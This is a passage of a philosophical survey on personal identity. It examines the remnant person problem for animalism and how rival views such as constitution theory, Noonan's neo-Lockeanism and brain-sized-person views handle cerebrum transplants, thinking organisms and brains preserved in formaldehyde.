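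When a living body is left behind, we have to decide which path is dominant. Madden says that the single word "thinking" obscures how many capacities go with the cerebrum, including colour discrimination, face recognition, storytelling and practical know-how. Francescotti reports two objections. Aakash Kotak doubts that these capacities outweigh the many biological, chemical and physical ones that stay with the body. David Hershenov considers a human mind that is very simple because of damage or immaturity. Its cerebrum would carry far fewer capacities, yet most people would still assume that the conscious subject had gone with it. It is also unclear what would make one way of counting capacities correct, since we can divide thinking into a dozen capacities but could divide digestion just as finely.

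Francescotti's own account aims to satisfy four intuitions. We are animals. We existed before we could think, and could go on existing after losing that ability. We would go with a thinking brain or cerebrum. And we could survive the gradual replacement of our organic parts by inorganic ones. He uses Robert Nozick's idea that a thing persists as its closest continuer. Suppose that *x* is a person made entirely of physical parts at one time, and *y* exists at another time. On the final version of his account, *y* is *x* if and only if:

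1. *y* is suitably physically continuous with *x*;
2. nothing else that exists at *y*'s time and is suitably physically continuous with *x* has more of the relevant psychological continuity with *x* than *y* has; and
3. *y* has significantly more of the suitable physical continuity with *x* than anything else that meets the second condition.

The thinker in the vat meets all three conditions. She is physically continuous with Ruth, and nothing else matches her psychological continuity with Ruth. The body on the table is much larger, but it fails the second condition. A foetus can meet that condition without any psychology, because nothing else at the time has any psychological continuity with the later adult either. When fission produces two equal continuers, neither meets the third condition and the donor ceases to exist.

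Francescotti says his account also stops Ruth from jumping across the room when the surgeons destroy her cerebrum, because her body is not physically continuous with the detached cerebrum. As he states them, though, the conditions do not prevent the jump. The body at the end of the story is physically continuous with Ruth as she was before the operation, and nothing that still exists has more psychological continuity with her, so it is Ruth. But the thinker in the vat was also Ruth, and the body was never that thinker, so the conditions lead to a contradiction. He could probably repair them by applying them moment by moment, so that once Ruth had gone with her cerebrum, only something continuous with the cerebrum could be her.

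A further problem arises when the cerebrum is put into Colin's head. The cerebrum is at least as continuous with the remnant as the whole resulting animal is, so Ruth might remain cerebrum-sized or cease to exist. Francescotti suggests a further restriction to exclude the cerebrum once it is part of a larger suitable continuer. He deliberately leaves "suitably" and "significantly" open, so that people with different views about physical continuity can accept the account. This makes the four intuitions easier to satisfy but the account harder to test.

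### Lim's parallel

Animalists have an argument against neo-Lockeans that closely resembles Johnston's. Suppose an accident leaves Ruth in a permanent vegetative state. If she could not survive without psychological continuity, the human being breathing in the hospital bed would not be Ruth. That human being would then have either existed before the accident, in the same place as Ruth, or come into existence when she lost her mental life. Neither is plausible, so the human being must be Ruth, and psychological continuity is not necessary for her survival.

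Lim (2023), in *What the Remnant Person Problem Really Implies*, argues that the dilemma about the remnant parallels this one, so animalists who deny that psychological continuity is necessary for our survival should also deny that biological continuity is. On this view, psychological continuity would sometimes be enough for us to survive, though we could also survive without it.

Lim thinks this points animalists towards anti-criterialism, the view that no informative condition is both necessary and sufficient for a person at one time to be identical with a person at another. "Somebody is Ruth if and only if she is Ruth" is true but uninformative, and anti-criterialists think we cannot replace it with anything more informative. They can still treat a continuing life or train of thought as good evidence that Ruth has survived.

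Removing the cerebrum from a living body leaves both a thinker in the vat and an unthinking human being on the table, so the two parallel arguments, each persuasive when taken separately, now conflict. One says that the thinker is Ruth if the surgeons did not create her, and the other says the same of the human being on the table. They cannot both be Ruth, so one of the arguments must fail here, unless another being shared her body before the operation or she is now in two pieces. An anti-criterialist can say that Ruth is in the vat without offering a general rule, but that doesn't explain where the other human being came from.

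### Replacing organic parts

Suppose technicians replace Ruth's cells with electronic parts, a few at a time over many years, without interrupting her thinking. Many people judge that she would survive. Francescotti notes that Lynne Rudder Baker, who defended the constitution view, presented this possibility in 2016 as a reason to reject animalism. The argument also assumes that no organism could survive becoming wholly inorganic. Accidentalists reject that assumption and say that Ruth was an organism and has become something else.

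Animalists who think we are essentially organisms have to say that Ruth ceases to exist at some point. Pruss's rule about prostheses suggests this could happen quite late. While the technicians replace only her limbs and organs, Ruth shrinks inside a mechanical body that is not part of her, and she could survive as a brain. Pruss finds it more plausible that she would fade out of existence if the replacement continued into the brain. He leaves open whether a mechanical device could become part of her if her body maintained or nourished it.

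Hybrid accounts are more permissive. On Langford's condition, Ruth could survive even total replacement, because psychological continuity is enough when there is no branching. Madden's condition seems to allow this too, if enough of her mental and physical capacities continue, but his later description of organisms relies on biochemical mechanisms, which an electronic Ruth would lack. Francescotti also requires physical continuity, so the replacement has to be gradual, and destroying Ruth and building a psychological duplicate would not save her.

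Sauchelli gives two definitions of a parcel of matter. If more than half of the original particles have to remain, Ruth cannot survive total replacement, but she cannot survive the ordinary turnover of matter in her body either. If a chain of overlapping physical connections is enough, she can survive total replacement as long as the technicians work slowly.

This case is easier for accidentalists than the removal of a cerebrum, because it leaves no breathing body behind. The technicians could produce one by saving all of Ruth's old cells and reassembling them, but an accidentalist could then say that they had built a new organism. Making an organism by assembling its parts is much less puzzling than making one by removing a cerebrum.

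## Do the rivals of animalism escape the problem?

On Johnston's own theory, the person in the vat is Ruth, and nobody begins or ceases to exist during the operation. He set out this theory, a version of the constitution view, in 1987, twenty years before the remnant person argument. Robinson, in *Human Beings, Human Animals, and Mentalistic Survival*, illustrates constitution with a cloak made of a piece of cloth and a button. If the button comes off and is destroyed, the cloth alone constitutes the cloak. The cloth still isn't identical with the cloak, because the button was once part of the cloak but never part of the cloth.

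Johnston calls each of us a "human being" and calls the organism that normally constitutes us our "body". In 2007 he also used "animal" for the human being rather than the organism, hence his subtitle, "My Body Is Not an Animal". Olson finds this confusing, since most people take human beings, and certainly animals, to be organisms by definition. He thinks the wording makes the theory look more familiar than it is, and that Parfit is more honest in saying outright that we are not human beings.

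Ruth's organism constitutes her before the operation, and her brain constitutes her while it is in the vat. Once the brain is in Colin's head, Colin's old organism constitutes her. Her former organism stays on the table and no longer constitutes anyone, and Colin dies with his brain. The story contains two people and two organisms, as a newcomer to philosophy would expect.

In his 1987 theory, Johnston treated psychological continuity as good evidence that someone has survived, like fingerprints, and not as what survival consists in. The theory was therefore not neo-Lockean. On Robinson's reading, Ruth could survive total and permanent amnesia as long as her brain kept functioning, but she would not go with her memories if a machine copied them into another brain.

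Johnston gave the brain this role because he held that "a person cannot be outlived by (what once was) his own mind" and that a mind is just the functioning of something like a brain. He supported this by pointing out that we keep track of ourselves by remembering our own experiences, without checking our bodies. Robinson objects that memory may be good at tracking minds without being good at tracking brains. If technicians gradually replaced the cells of people's brains with silicon chips, memory would be better evidence of having the same organism than of having the same brain. If Robinson is right, the 1987 argument gives us little reason to prefer Johnston's theory to animalism, and most of the reason has to come from the remnant person problem.

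Johnston has since changed the theory. By 2024 he held that each of us is an embodied will, a conscious subject who can recognise things as valuable and act to secure them. Such a subject needs an embodiment to support her experiences and carry out her actions, but she is not identical with it and could have had a different one. So Ruth could be embodied by an organism in the morning and by a brain in the afternoon. But a brain with no connections outside its vat might not be enough, since it would give her no way to act on her surroundings.

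### When does a brain constitute someone?

Olson argues that the constitution view has a remnant person problem of its own:

1. Before the operation, Ruth's organism constitutes her.
2. Her brain does not constitute a person while it is in her head. If it did, there would be a brain-sized person inside the full-sized one, and Ruth would have to wonder which of them she was.
3. In the vat, the brain does constitute a person.
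4. The surgeons only cut away tissue that had sustained the brain.
5. So you can make a brain constitute a person merely by cutting away sustaining tissue, and you can stop it from doing so by putting such tissue back.

Olson thinks this is about as mysterious as creating a person in the same way. He adds that if Johnston could explain it, animalists could use the same explanation and say that Ruth's brain becomes a person in the vat for whatever reason Johnston thinks it comes to constitute one. This would be a version of remnant cerebralism, and there would still be four people in the story.

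The charge seems weaker than the one against animalism. On Johnston's view the person in the vat is not new, so the view does not violate the creation principle. Only Ruth's relation to her brain changes, and a thing's relations can change without anything happening to it, as when you become the oldest person in a room because someone older leaves.

Duncan reports that Madden, in his essay for the 2016 collection, defended the creation of a remnant person by comparing it to sculpture, which also makes something by removing what surrounds it. A constitution theorist could say that part of a block of marble comes to constitute a statue when the sculptor chips away the rest. But the sculptor has to remove the surrounding marble because a statue needs a surface of a certain shape. Olson is still entitled to ask why a thinker's brain would need to be free of a skull, since that isn't obvious.

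### Tibbles and Tib

Noonan offers one in *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons*. If someone cuts off your foot, you go on existing and stay conscious. You now share all your matter with what was previously only a part of you, everything except the foot. That part didn't constitute you before, simply because you also had a foot. Noonan thinks removing a brain is a more extreme mutilation of the same kind, in which a continuously conscious being gets smaller.

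His model is an old puzzle about a cat. Tibbles is sitting on a mat. Tib is all of Tibbles except the tail, so Tib is part of a cat but not a cat. Then Tibbles loses the tail and survives, and now Tibbles and Tib have exactly the same matter. Whether something is a cat depends on its history as well as its present state, and Tib was previously only part of a cat. So we don't have to say that a new cat has replaced Tibbles, that Tib has turned into a cat, or that there are now two cats on the mat.

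Ruth corresponds to Tibbles, her brain to Tib, and the rest of her body to the tail. Before the operation, her brain does not constitute her, because she is bigger than her brain. Once the brain is removed, it constitutes her because she has lost everything else. When the surgeons put it into Colin's head, she gains new parts and is bigger than her brain again. This account does not require flesh to have a mysterious power to stop brains from constituting people.

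According to Noonan, an animalist cannot say this, because on the animalist's view no conscious being persists through the mutilation. Ruth stays on the table, and whoever is in the vat was not a larger person an hour ago. Noonan is right about animalists who think Ruth stays on the table. An accidentalist, who thinks Ruth is in the vat, could give the same reply, but would have to accept that Ruth and her brain are two things with the same matter. Most animalists don't want to accept that, since their main argument depends on rejecting such pairs. The accidentalist would still have to explain where the breathing organism on the table came from, whereas on the constitution view it was there all along.

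So Noonan's reply meets Olson's charge as Olson stated it. But it requires different things to share their matter, and that has a price.

### The other thinker in the chair

Rivals of animalism that escape the problem must instead answer the thinking-animal argument. If the organism that shares Ruth's matter thinks too, there are two thinkers in her chair, and she may be unable to tell which one she is.

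Sydney Shoemaker, a leading neo-Lockean, replies that the organism does not think. As Noonan explains, Shoemaker distinguishes thin properties, such as size and shape, from thick ones. Things that share their matter share their thin properties, but they can differ in their thick properties if they persist in different ways. Shoemaker takes mental properties to be thick, so only something that persists by psychological continuity can have them. He says the same of dogs. If Fido's brain were transplanted, Fido would go with it, so he is not identical with the organism that shares his matter, and that organism feels nothing. Shoemaker can therefore agree that we are animals in the sense in which dogs are.

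Noonan finds it hard to believe that Ruth could think that it is raining while the organism that has shared her matter for decades does not. They differ only in their distant past, in their future, or in what would happen to them in hypothetical operations. These differences don't seem able to determine whether something is thinking now. Olson (2015), in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, objects that if organisms can't think, being alive must be incompatible with having beliefs, which he calls "a monstrous dualism of mind and life".

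In *The Thinking Animal Problem and Person Pronoun Revisionism*, Noonan accepts that the organism thinks but denies that it thinks about itself when it thinks "I". The argument has four premises: (1) "I"-thoughts refer only to people; (2) people persist by psychological continuity; (3) some healthy adult human organisms do not persist that way, since they were once foetuses to which nothing psychological connects them; and (4) healthy adult human organisms have true "I"-thoughts. So these organisms' "I"-thoughts are about something else, which can only be the people who share their matter.

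When Ruth thinks "I would go with my brain", her organism has the same thought. But in both cases the thought is about Ruth, and if the neo-Lockeans are right, it is true. So Ruth needn't worry that she is the thinker who has made a mistake.

On Noonan's view, an organism as intelligent as Ruth cannot refer to itself as "I" because it does not persist by psychological continuity. Persisting that way means having a certain kind of past and future, which no amount of present intelligence can guarantee, just as it can't guarantee that you will one day be prime minister. The organism can still refer to itself in other ways, for instance as "the animal".

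Noonan calls it a very good question why "I" can refer only to things with that sort of history, and the only answer he sees is the transplant intuition, that Ruth would go with her brain. An animalist who has already rejected that intuition has no reason to accept the second premise. Noonan has shown what he set out to show, that a neo-Lockean can consistently believe in two thinkers, but an animalist will still think that one of them is surplus.

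The answer also brings back a difficulty about the vat. If an organism can think because it has shared Ruth's matter for long enough, her brain ought to be able to think once it has shared her matter for a day or two. If the brain could not already think in her head, the surgeons have given an unthinking object the ability to think by cutting away sustaining tissue, which is what made remnant cerebralism so hard to believe. If it could, a third thinker was there all along, besides Ruth and the organism. Noonan could probably accept a third thinker, since he tells neo-Lockeans to celebrate a multiplicity of them, and the brain's "I" would refer to Ruth, as the organism's does. Shoemaker avoids the difficulty because he holds that neither the organism nor the brain ever thinks, but he has to defend the claim that a healthy human organism has no mental life.

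### Brain-sized people

Noonan's reply assumes that Ruth was as big as her body before the surgeons began. On the brain view, she was never bigger than her brain. Removing the brain moves her out of her head and into the vat, and nobody comes into existence or becomes a person. Olson compares a transplant on this view to repotting a plant, and he agrees that the view would solve the remnant person problem.

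Parfit adopted a related view in 2012. As Olson describes it, each of us is the part of a human organism that thinks in the strictest sense. The organism thinks only derivatively, by having Ruth as a part, much as a locomotive is powerful because it has a powerful engine. This view may also answer the thinking-animal argument, since it implies that only one thing in the chair thinks in its own right.

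Campbell and McMahan (2016) defend a similar view in *Animalism and the Varieties of Conjoined Twinning*, a revision of a 2010 paper. Assuming for simplicity that the mind is the brain, they identify a person with the areas of her brain that make her capable of consciousness. On their view, an organism is conscious only by having a part that is conscious, as a car honks by having a horn that honks.

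Their main evidence comes from conjoined twins. Abigail and Brittany Hensel have two heads and one torso. Each has her own thoughts and controls the limbs on her own side, but they share a liver, a circulatory system and much else. If they share a single organism, they cannot both be identical with it. Animalists usually reply that there are two overlapping organisms, because the twins have two brainstems, two hearts and two stomachs.

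Campbell and McMahan answer with the opposite condition, in which two bodies share a head. In one reported case, the twins had a single cerebrum but two brainstems and two hearts. They died twenty minutes after delivery, but a similar pair might survive and become self-conscious. By the animalist's reasoning there would be two organisms and so two of us, but only one mind. This is a better argument than the Hensel case alone, because it prevents animalists from simply counting organs.

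Olson asks why the thinker should be the size of a brain. The best principle he can find to support this is that a true thinker contains only what is directly involved in its thinking. On this principle, Ruth's feet are not part of her. But her heart supplies the blood without which she could not think, and it is hard to say why that involvement is merely indirect. The principle may also make her too small. If different neurons are at work when she imagines a face and when she tries to remember a name, one part of her brain does the imagining and another the remembering, and nothing does both. A defender could reply that a thinker includes whatever supports her general capacity for thought, as Campbell and McMahan's definition suggests, but this would not settle whether her heart is part of her.

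### The brain in formaldehyde

When someone dies, a technician can preserve her brain in formaldehyde. The brain in the jar seems to be the one that was in her head. So if Ruth is her brain, she could end up in a jar, and someone who pointed at the preserved brain and said "This is Ruth" would be literally right. Her brain also existed early in gestation, before it could support thought. On the brain view, then, a person can survive without psychological continuity. Olson suggests that people who dislike the idea of staying behind with an empty head will not like becoming a specimen either, and he notes that preserving a brain is already possible.

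Parfit could not accept this, because he thought we persist only if our psychology does. He preferred to say that a person is related to her brain roughly as an animal is related to its body. Olson takes this to mean that Ruth is a "functioning brain", which has the same matter as her brain but ceases to exist when it can no longer support thought. But then her brain is physically just like her and has no superfluous parts, so Parfit can't explain why it doesn't think too. He still faces the problem of the second thinker, which is now Ruth's brain. Noonan makes the same objection.

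Olson also sees no better reason to believe in functioning brains than in sober brains or waking brains, which would cease to exist whenever we fell asleep. If all of these existed and could think, there would be a vast number of people in every head.

Campbell and McMahan distinguish a functional brain, which cannot exist without the capacity for consciousness, from a mere brain, which can. They avoid the second thinker by denying that the two ever exist together. When Ruth's functional brain permanently loses that capacity, it ceases to exist and its matter comes to compose a mere brain, so the mere brain in the jar was never in her head. Campbell has some sympathy for a more drastic alternative, on which the jar contains only particles arranged like a brain.

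Olson replies that if we are so badly wrong about which brain is in the jar, we can't be confident that the brain in the vat is the one that was in Ruth's head. This inference seems hasty, because the brain in the vat never stops supporting thought, which gives Campbell and McMahan a reason to treat the two cases differently. They point out that Olson once said much the same about death, that the organism ceases to exist and a new object, the corpse, takes its place. Their view is no stranger than that, although few people who saw the brain go into the jar would believe that it had just come into existence.

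Hud Hudson's version relies on temporal parts. On this view Ruth is a stretch of her brain's existence, from when its psychological continuity begins to when it ends. The whole brain does not think in its own right, because it also has foetal and preserved stages that play no part in thinking. Olson regards this as perhaps the best way to rescue Parfit's position, but Parfit never endorsed temporal parts. He could instead have accepted that we are brains in the ordinary sense and might end up in jars. Olson points out that Parfit could have added that this doesn't matter, since he did not think we have reason to care about identity for its own sake.
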